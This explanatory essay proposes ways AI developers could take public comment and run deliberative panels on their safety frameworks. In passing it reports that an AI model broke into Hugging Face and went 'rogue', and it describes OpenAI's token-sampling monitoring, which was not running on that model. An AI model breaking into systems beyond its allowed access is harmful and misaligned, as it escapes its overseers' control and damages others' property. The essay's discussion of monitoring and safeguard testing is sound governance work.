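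After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from December 2023 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). No title on OpenAI's *Safety* news page between 7 October and 9 November announced a new framework or a call for comments. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described several processes the company had introduced since July, including safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and a safety review before a model moves to the next stage of use. OpenAI's practice had clearly changed by then, but these posts don't establish whether it had finished the rewrite or asked outsiders about it.

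The other four large developers also gave experts a role in their 2025 frameworks. Meta brought outside specialists into its threat modelling, and Microsoft planned to involve qualified outside experts in evaluations where appropriate. Google DeepMind said it might engage outside parties, including governments. xAI's section on transparency and third-party review mostly covered what it might publish. All four may have changed their practice since.

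It is unclear whether any developer has published a draft safety framework, invited public comments and then answered them. OpenAI labelled its first Preparedness Framework a beta. An outside commentary, *OpenAI's preparedness framework*, praised its clarity and offered recommendations. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced a sharper focus on specific risks and stronger requirements for minimising them. Comparing the two versions doesn't show whether outside recommendations prompted any of the changes.

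In May 2024, OpenAI published a first draft of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, and for two weeks anyone could comment on it through an online form. OpenAI could presumably do the same with its safety framework. Developers already promised at Seoul to explain how, if at all, the public takes part.

### What governments have learned from public comment

Most of the evidence on public comment comes from government agencies. Since 1946, American agencies have generally had to publish a proposed regulation, accept comments and explain the final version. A court can strike down a regulation if the agency ignored a significant comment. A developer that ignores one faces no such penalty, so comments would probably achieve less at a company than they do at an agency.

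Businesses seem to influence the outcome of public comment processes more than other commenters do. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) compared roughly 1,700 comments on about 40 regulations with the changes that four federal agencies then made. Businesses had sent more than half the comments. The agencies tended to move towards what businesses wanted, and more so when businesses made up a larger share of the commenters. Golden (1998) studied 11 regulations from three agencies and found that businesses did not consistently dominate. Neither study was an experiment, and companies may do well partly because they send better evidence. For a developer, the likely risk is that corporate customers will write more detailed comments than the people its models could harm.

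*Lost in the Flood?* (Balla, Beck and colleagues, 2022) examined more than 1,000 organised letter campaigns aimed at the US Environmental Protection Agency between 2012 and 2016, and found that the agency generally responded less to them than to detailed technical comments. This is defensible, since copies of a letter add no new arguments. The Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises agencies on procedure, recommended in 2021 that agencies use software to group identical comments, after which they could display one example with the number received.

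An agency that relied on comment counts would be easy to mislead. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on repealing its net neutrality rules, which had stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic. New York's attorney general reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by the broadband industry produced about 8.5 million of them, many in the names of real people who had not agreed. A 19-year-old college student who opposed the repeal submitted another 7.7 million under invented names.

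AI makes fake comments harder to spot because each one can be different. In 2019 Weiss, then a student at Harvard, used a language model to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme and submitted them to the federal website. They made up more than half of the 1,810 comments the site received. He then told the agency and withdrew them. When he asked people to tell his comments from human ones, they were right about half the time, no better than guessing, and today's models write much better than the one he used.

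Language models can also help staff read the comments. In *The need for trust*, the AI company Imbue describes how it analysed about 1,200 comments on AI accountability that individuals had sent to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another Commerce Department agency. Imbue first asked a model an open-ended question about the concerns each comment raised, but a list of yes-or-no questions gave more reliable answers. To check the model, Imbue's staff answered the same questions for a sample of comments, and a larger group of paid or volunteer readers answered them for many more. The team then revised the questions and instructions until it was fairly confident in the results.

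Some of the problems came from the questions. Imbue had asked about loss of privacy and misuse of data together, and got more reliable answers when it asked only about privacy. The model also handled comments poorly when they used graphics or languages other than English. A company that relied on the model without checking its output could easily have missed those commenters' views.

Artists make up 1.6% of American workers, but 21% of the commenters described themselves as artists. The commenters' main concerns were copyright and personal income, and three-quarters of them wanted AI regulation. A developer can't use these figures to determine what the public thinks, but they do show that people who expect to lose something will make the effort to explain why.

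### A procedure for developers

A developer could run a full comment process in about eleven weeks.

| Step | Who does it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the draft with questions and evidence | The team that wrote it | Day 0 |
| Receive submissions | A docket manager | Days 1–30 |
| Group copies and list every distinct point | Two readers for each submission | Days 31–45 |
| Recommend an answer to each point | A named owner | Days 46–60 |
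| Decide | Whoever approves the framework | Days 61–70 |
| Publish the answers and a marked-up text | The docket manager | Day 75 |

The developer should ask specific questions that let people evaluate a concrete proposal, such as "We propose to exempt models that only our own staff use from the safety review. What danger would this miss?" A broad question like "What do you think of our thresholds?" will mostly attract general opinions about AI. The developer should also publish the evidence behind each change and the alternatives it rejected, or commenters will spend their time suggesting things it has already tried.

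A docket is the public file of everything people submit. It needs a confidential channel for working attacks and other dangerous details, and the developer should publish how many submissions came that way. Commenters should disclose who paid for their work. Staff need to check data and claims of personal experience before relying on them, but they don't need to verify every commenter's identity, because an argument is equally good whoever makes it.

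The company then assigns each distinct point to an owner who knows the subject. It publishes a response document that gives its decision on each point, the reasons, and the owner's role. Owners may be reluctant to admit faults in their own work, so someone from another team should review any point the owner wants to decline. Anthropic already publishes marked-up versions of many of its policy updates. To run this process, it would also have to publish a draft beforehand and a list of answers afterwards.

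A developer that splits public comments into separate points can lose the main objection. In October 2026, the press obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that safety advocates thought the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, publicly addressed four main criticisms and promised to revise the language on overriding state laws. But thezvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, objected that Cimino had addressed specific concerns at the margin without acknowledging the central problems with the bill or with circulating it. A response document should therefore answer objections to the whole draft before objections to individual clauses,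 and the person who approved the draft should write the answers to the objections to the whole.

### Urgent changes

Some safeguards, such as OpenAI's new monitoring, are too urgent to delay eleven weeks for public comment. The monitoring samples every token that a model produces and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity. Constantin reports that it was not running on the model that broke into Hugging Face, because OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI began monitoring all use of Astra with tools on 7 August, 11 days before it announced the rewrite of its framework.

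In an emergency, American agencies can issue an "interim final rule", which takes effect immediately and is open to comment afterwards. A developer could change its safety framework in the same way, with the change expiring after, say, 90 days unless the company has published its answers to the comments. Outside commenters might suggest a cheaper alternative to OpenAI's monitoring, which adds roughly 20% to computing costs, or point out a kind of activity that it misses.

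This faster route should normally be open only to changes that tighten safeguards. A developer that wants to loosen a safeguard can usually wait, unless the safeguard is causing serious harm. California already requires large developers to publish any material change to their frameworks, with a justification, within 30 days, so they have to do much of the writing anyway.

Minor edits don't need a public comment docket either. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect in the 134 days from 24 February to 8 July 2026, and nobody could have held five full consultations in that time. The clarifications in version 3.1 didn't need one. The rewrite in version 3.0 did, and version 3.3 probably did too, because it revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists such changes after the company has made them. A short notice before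 each change, classifying it as minor or major, would let readers challenge the classification.

### Where comment fits in the risk cycle

Different stages of risk management call for different questions.

| Stage | A question for the public | When to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of risks | What serious harm is missing from our list? | Before each yearly review |
| Thresholds | How much added danger is too much, and who would bear it? | Before adopting or changing a threshold |
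| Safeguards | Whom do our safeguards fail to protect or wrongly block? | Before a major change |
| Release | Did we apply our own criteria properly? | After publishing the system card |
| Review | Which incidents did the framework fail to prevent? | At each yearly review |

Open comment is least suitable for deciding whether to release a particular model. Much of the evidence is confidential at that point, and a developer under pressure to ship won't delay a release by two months to read comments. The developer can instead invite public comment on its release criteria in advance, have experts check the unreleased model against those criteria, and take public comment on the result later.

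### An invented docket

Suppose a developer publishes a revised framework and receives 5,000 submissions. Software finds that 4,400 of them are copies of three letters:

- 2,600 ask the company to stop training more capable models until outside experts agree that the next one is safe.
- 1,300 ask it to remove its biology filters because they block students and teachers.
- 500 ask it to let outside testers publish without its permission.

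If the company treated submissions as votes, it would have to stop training, because 52% of them contain that request. Anyone who disagreed could reverse the result by submitting a few thousand letters, which a language model could write in an afternoon.

The staff instead read each form letter once, list its arguments, and record who organised it and how many copies arrived. If someone has added an argument to a copy, the staff count it among the 600 distinct submissions. Two people separately read each distinct submission. At 15 minutes a reading, this takes 300 hours, or just under two weeks for four people. Reading all 5,000 submissions this way would take 2,500 hours.

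Of the 600, 90 have nothing to do with the framework. The other 510 make many of the same arguments, and the readers reduce them to 74 distinct points. The three letters contain seven points, five of which are already on the list, so the total is 76. The developer accepts 11, accepts 14 in part, declines 38 and postpones 13 to a dated review. Four of the entries look like this:

| Point | Who raised it | Owner | Decision |
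|---|---|---|---|
| Stop training until outside experts agree | 2,600 copies and 45 others | Chief executive | Declined, with reasons and a list of results that would make the company stop |
| Filters block ordinary teaching | 1,300 copies and 60 others | Head of biology safeguards | Accepted in part: filters stay, but verified teachers can appeal |
| Testers need permission to publish | 500 copies and 20 others | General counsel | Accepted, with a 30-day delay for flaws not yet fixed |
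| Filters miss dangerous requests in Tagalog | One translator | Head of safeguard testing | Accepted: tests will cover 12 languages |

The translator's comment is probably the most valuable in the docket. She used the confidential channel to send 40 requests that the filters should have blocked. They missed nine in Tagalog and one in English. The safeguards team repeats the test with 400 requests in each language and finds that the filters miss 84 in Tagalog (21%) and 12 in English (3%). It fixes the fault immediately, before anyone publishes it.

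The teachers' letter makes a factual claim. The number of copies is weak evidence for it because one organisation wrote the text, but the developer can check the claim against its own records, however many people sent the letter. The developer samples 1,000 blocked biology conversations and finds that 140 were ordinary coursework.

The company can't answer people who want training to stop with a sample of records, because they disagree with it about how much risk is acceptable. The 2,600 copies of the same comment show that a group cares enough to organise, but not how many other people agree. The company could learn more about that from a survey or citizens' panel. The chief executive should still answer the group's argument and explain why the company thinks it may continue when outside experts haven't agreed.

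Once people have drawn up the list of 76 points for this docket, staff could turn them into yes-or-no questions, as Imbue did, and use a language model to find which submissions raise each one. If the model missed a point one time in ten, it would overlook about six of the 60 distinct submissions about teaching, which would hardly matter. But it would also have a one-in-ten chance of overlooking the translator's comment, and the list would include a question about Tagalog only if a person had already noticed that comment. People should therefore read all the distinct submissions and use the model to check their work.

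### Whether it is worth doing

It is reasonable for a developer to keep using experts for technical scrutiny and to open a public docket when it proposes a major change. People can know something useful without being experts in AI, as a translator or a teacher would in the invented case, and expertise doesn't settle who should bear a risk. Some developers will object that the public knows too little about frontier AI. This is true of many technical questions, and an open docket may yield little about biological weapons that a dozen specialists couldn't have supplied. The comments to the NTIA partly support this objection, because most safety frameworks don't cover copyright or lost income.

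The objection about delay is easier to answer, because a developer can tighten a safeguard first and ask for comments afterwards. It could abuse this by calling every change urgent. The expiry date helps prevent that, and so would publishing how often the developer has used the faster route.

The most serious worry is that a comment process would be for show, with the company choosing the questions, judging the answers and then advertising the number of submissions as a sign of public support. Anthropic said that neither of the changes it made after hearing from readers in April significantly altered the substance of its policy. If a full comment process produced only clarifications of that kind, the public would have helped draft the policy without influencing the company's decisions.

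A developer could make its promise to answer public comments more binding by writing the comment procedure into the framework itself. In California, missing a promised 75-day deadline for answers might then carry a penalty, so company lawyers may advise against promising anything so definite. Even an enforceable deadline would only guarantee a reply, and the company could still reject every important suggestion.

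The process also takes up commenters' time. If the 600 people who wrote their own submissions spent two hours each, they gave the developer 1,200 hours of work, four times what its staff spent reading the submissions. A developer that has already decided should publish its reasons instead of asking for comments.

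## Asking a representative public through surveys and deliberation

People decide for themselves whether to answer an open call for comments, so the views of those who respond can differ greatly from everyone else's. If 20% of a population wanted a developer to stop training more capable models, and those people were ten times as likely as others to write in, they would supply about 71% of the comments. Collecting more comments wouldn't correct this imbalance, because the same kind of people would keep writing.

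In a random sample, the researcher chooses participants by chance. When random samples of 1,000 adults answer a yes-or-no question, the result will fall within about 3 percentage points of the true figure in 95 samples out of 100. The usual formula for this margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of people and p is the share who say yes. The margin is widest when p is one half, which gives 3.1 points for 1,000 people and 1.4 points for 5,000. The formula does not apply to a survey of 5,000 volunteers, because it assumes that chance alone decided who answered.

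Even for a random sample, the margin of error doesn't account for misleading questions or people who refuse to take part. Developers and their partners have also usually relied on weaker samples than truly random ones, such as those from a survey company that matches participants to the population by age, gender, income and region. Matched samples are far better than an open docket, but they can still include too many people who like technology.

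### What deliberation adds

An ordinary poll records what people think before they have studied a question. A Quinnipiac University poll in March 2026 found that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% in October, according to Mint's *AI giants go on charm offensive to avert public backlash*. A developer should take that result seriously but can't turn it into a capability threshold, because it doesn't show which harms people had in mind or what they would give up to avoid them.

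Deliberative polling, which James Fishkin of Stanford University developed in the late 1980s, gives people time to think an issue through. According to Democracy Technologies, organisers first survey a representative sample and then bring the participants together to talk. In the forums that Meta runs with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, participants read briefing materials, discuss the issues online in groups of eight to ten, question experts, and then take a second survey. Meta also provides help with internet access and childcare to those who need it, which helps keep people who are poor or have small children in the sample.

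Opinions can change between the two surveys for reasons other than deliberation, such as a frightening news story. For the 2024 forum, Stanford therefore had a control group of 1,033 people who took both surveys but didn't deliberate, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025). Suppose support for a rule rose from 50% to 62% among participants and from 50% to 55% in the control group. Deliberation would then account for about 7 of the 12 points. A slanted briefing could have the same effect, so this wouldn't prove that the participants had become wiser.

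### What developers have asked about their models' behaviour

The main exercises differ a good deal in method, and most of them concern how a model should behave.

| Exercise | Participants | What they did | Change the developer has reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | 1,002 US adults | Proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on them | One new principle, on disability rights |
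| OpenAI, risk priorities, June 2023 | 1,000 US adults | Ranked concerns about AI safety | None named |
| Meta, chatbots, October 2023 | 1,545 people in four countries | Deliberated | User notifications, chatbot memory, a neutral default |
| Meta, AI agents, October 2024 | 887 people in five countries | Deliberated | None named |
| OpenAI, Model Spec, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Ranked responses from models | Some changes to the Model Spec |
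| Meta, Microsoft and four other companies, AI agents, November 2025 | 503 people in India and the US | Deliberated | None named by Meta |

Anthropic ran the first exercise with the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), an organisation that develops ways for the public to influence technology. Anthropic trains its models to follow a "constitution", a written list of principles, and the partners wanted to see what would happen if the public wrote one. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant statements, leaving 275.

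*Alignment as Jurisprudence*, a paper from May 2026, points out that a process like this involves a kind of majority rule. Huang and colleagues had tried to limit that problem. They used voting patterns to sort participants into two opinion groups, then scored each statement by multiplying the share of each group likely to agree with it. Suppose one group contains two-thirds of the participants and 95% of it agrees with a statement, but only 40% of the other group does. More than three-quarters of all participants would agree, but the statement would score only 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38, well below the cut-off of about 0.72. This method protects a minority large enough to form its own opinion group, but a few people who bear most of a particular risk could still be outvoted within a larger group.

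The public constitution shared about half its concepts with Anthropic's own and put more emphasis on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities. The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The model with the public constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test and did about as well as the other model at language and mathematics. The researchers had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it disclosed that it had added a principle on disability rights from this research, a small change that outsiders can trace to the public's input.

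OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a successor with a more international group. Participants ranked four possible responses to each of at least five prompts without reading the Model Spec, and an OpenAI model ranked the same responses according to the Spec. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time and differed mainly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI acknowledges that the 80% figure partly reflects how its model interpreted an ambiguous document. Participants also had to read English, and about a third lived in the United States, so they didn't represent the populations of the 19 countries in the study.

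OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest on principle or because they weren't feasible. It didn't ask participants whether the final wording matched what they had meant. It also warned that it was less likely to accept changes to rules higher up the Spec's hierarchy, especially those it sets for the whole platform. OpenAI has since said in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is still investing in this kind of public feedback.

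Meta has reported the most changes, though they are hard to verify. In *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*, Meta credits the forum with helping its designers choose a more neutral default and with guiding features such as notifications about how its AI uses data. Participants also overwhelmingly agreed that chatbots should draw on users' past conversations, as long as users knew. This suited Meta, which was building personalised chatbots, so it is weak evidence that a forum can get the company to do something it would rather not do.

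Participants in Meta's 2024 forum favoured AI agents that remember earlier conversations and respond to emotional cues. Afterwards, Meta promised to disclose more about how it used the results, and Stanford planned calls to update past participants, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*. In March 2026, Meta's page on the forum, *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI*, still listed findings but no resulting changes.

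The forum of November 2025 was the first to involve several companies. Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash joined Meta and Microsoft, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not take part. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants were comfortable with agents doing low-risk tasks but wary of letting them handle medical or financial ones. They became more open to the riskier uses if an agent needed the user's approval before completing an action. If the 503 participants were split about evenly between India and the United States, the margin of error for each country would be about 6 points at best, so small differences between the two could be due to chance. Stanford planned another forum for 2026, with more companies and a wider range of questions.

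### What they have asked about risk

People killed in a biological attack may never have used the model that helped the attacker, so they couldn't have protected themselves by changing the settings or switching chatbots, as a user who dislikes a chatbot's tone can. Developers therefore need to ask the public which harms to deal with first, how much risk is acceptable and who should bear it, separately from asking users about preferences such as tone.

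Only the 2023 exercise with OpenAI was mainly about the first of these, and none was mainly about the other two. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) reports that the survey asked participants what they most wanted to ensure as companies try to make AI safe. Participants also repeatedly chose between two answers from other people, which produced a ranking of 136 statements. The top statement was a worry that people would rely too much on something they didn't understand. Statements about oversight, understanding and governance ranked above those about any specific type of harm. Misuse ranked highest among the specific harms.

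That ranking was of little use to OpenAI's safety team because the misuse category included scams, surveillance and misinformation as well as biological weapons. A high score doesn't show how worried people were about any one of them. Six participants discussed their concerns with OpenAI at a roundtable, where one compared relying on ChatGPT to losing the ability to navigate without GPS. The organisers picked these six from the first people to volunteer and respond, so the group wasn't representative.

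OpenAI had agreed to consider the results and respond. In its reply, it accepted that overreliance needed more thorough evaluation and described work it was already doing. It expressed general support for the recommendations, which included monitoring the effects of models after release, but did not commit to a specific change.

The risks discussed at the 2025 forum were mostly ones that users take with their own health or money. Someone who approves a bank transfer by their own agent, for example, has not accepted the risk that a stranger's agent will break into a hospital's computers. Developers therefore can't infer from participants' support for approval buttons how much risk people will accept from other people's use of AI.

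Neither the developers nor the organisers have publicly reported a capability threshold or release decision that changed because of these exercises. The changes they have reported all concern what models say or how products work. An exercise may have influenced a decision privately, but developers would have good reason to publicise that.

### What experts can settle and what they can't

Experts are better placed than the public to estimate how likely a harm is, how many people it would affect and how much a safeguard would reduce it. The case for asking the public is that this expertise doesn't give experts special authority over whether the benefits justify the remaining risk, particularly when other people would bear it. For example, a virologist may know far more than a bus driver about how an outbreak would spread, but it could kill either of them, so both have a stake in how much risk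 is accepted.

At a New York City Council hearing in October 2026, Speaker Julie Menin asked AI executives to quantify the worst-case risk. Dugan reports in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* that Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development, said she didn't know. Dwyer added that a 1%, 10% or 20% chance of catastrophe would be equally unacceptable.

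Experts have given estimates far above 1%. MIT surveyed 272 experts, who thought that 18 of 24 categories of risk each had a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe before 2030, according to Semafor's *Trump eyes more AI restrictions following OpenAI’s model going rogue*. "Catastrophe" could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so the experts weren't necessarily predicting mass deaths. Dwyer's answer also leaves the acceptable level undefined. A limit below 1% could be 1 in 200 or 1 in a million, and a safety team would need very different safeguards for each.

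A public panel could help set a limit on risk. Suppose a developer's experts estimate that releasing a model now would add between a 1-in-2,000 and a 1-in-20,000 chance each year of an attack that kills at least 1,000 people. Waiting six months for better filters would cut that added risk by three-quarters, to between 1 in 8,000 and 1 in 80,000. A representative panel hears the evidence, including what people would lose from the delay, and decides that the limit should be 1 in 10,000.

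The model exceeds the limit even after the delay under the pessimistic estimate, but the developer could release it immediately under the optimistic one. The panel therefore also has to decide how sure the developer must be that the model is within the limit. It might require even the pessimistic estimate to fall below the limit, in which case the developer needs stronger safeguards or better evidence. The developer could write both of the panel's answers into its safety framework before it has a finished model and a launch date it wants to keep.

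*Chain of Alignment*, a 2024 paper, applied a similar division to model behaviour. Members of the public set goals for how a model should respond to prompts about mental health, and specialists wrote rules meant to achieve them. Risk is harder to divide this way because experts make a value judgement when they decide to count deaths but not lost jobs, and most people struggle to compare very small probabilities. Experts also disagree about the probabilities, so organisers should show the panel the range of estimates and the reasons for it rather than one average.

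### Who chooses the question

A company can influence the result before anyone votes. In the 2023 risk exercise, the Collective Intelligence Project wrote 92 of the 136 statements and removed statements it thought nobody could act on, such as one saying that humanity should not be "dabbling in AI AT ALL". The organisers wanted statements that could lead to new evaluations, but this rule excluded an opinion that some participants held and that a developer would least like to hear. Meta's 2024 forum asked how AI agents should provide "proactive, personalized experiences", which assumes that they should.

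Funding creates a similar problem. Meta sponsored the 2023 chatbot forum, according to the Behavioural Insights Team, which designed and ran it. In the Associated Press's *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026), experts and former government evaluators said the companies seemed to be trying to set the terms for their own safety protocols. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, argued that the companies were more comfortable discussing unproven threats than AI's current use in war.

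Independent organisers are the best remedy if they control the agenda as well as the meetings. For the 2025 forum, outside academics and non-profits, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, checked that the briefing materials were accurate and balanced. Such checks can correct a misleading paragraph, but they don't help much if the company has left out the most important question. The developer could instead pay the full cost in advance and let an outside body choose the questions and publish the results. There is some public support for giving outsiders this role. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) cites a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts more than industry or the federal government on AI guardrails.

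Participants should also be able to add questions. In the 2023 risk exercise they wrote only 44 of the statements, but these included all of the top five. Organisers can also test their wording by giving half the sample a different version. With 500 randomly assigned people in each half, a difference of more than about 6 percentage points would suggest that the wording affected the answers, because a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

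### People in other countries

An American developer's models can harm people almost anywhere, so a panel of Americans can't represent everyone at risk. Holding separate national panels, as Meta and Stanford did in 2024, is a reasonable start. Patel and Wilson favour a global assembly in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (2025), partly because they think national governments are too busy competing with each other. Deciding how much weight each country should get is difficult. If organisers weight the results by population, India and China will dominate, but if they count every country equally, a few thousand people could have as much say as a billion.

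Developers can avoid this problem for many questions about behaviour, since a chatbot can follow different norms in Turkey and Brazil. They can't avoid it for pandemic risks, because a pandemic would cross borders whatever each country had chosen. For risks like this, a developer could publish each country's result separately and explain why it chose a limit that some countries had rejected. The developer would still be imposing a risk on people who had refused it, but could no longer claim that they had agreed.

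### Making the company answer

The developers in these exercises remained free to ignore the results. They have some good reasons not to let a panel make the final decision, since a panel can be wrong and can't respond to evidence that arrives after it ends, but they should still respond to its recommendations. Before the panel meets, the developer could state which decision the panel will influence, who will make that decision and when the developer will reply. It could then answer each recommendation publicly, as it would in a response document after an open comment period.

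The parliament of Belgium's German-speaking community has worked under a similar duty since 2019. A permanent citizens' council chooses topics for randomly selected assemblies. Elected representatives still make the law, but they must give reasons if they reject an assembly's recommendations. A company's directors could likewise keep the final decision, although voters can't remove them for giving a bad answer.

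*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes giving the public more power through a council of 100 randomly selected Americans. After three months of training, the council would choose three model constitutions from those submitted by developers, researchers and members of the public. Some federal contracts would require companies to train models on one of the three. The government could use the same approach for risk by having a council choose between limits and requiring contractors to meet them.

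That would give developers a strong financial reason to comply, but the proposal relies on CAISI to assess the options and advise the council when AI capabilities change. The council's evidence would therefore depend on whether the White House let CAISI report freely. The council would need the right to call other experts, including some whom neither the government nor the companies chose.
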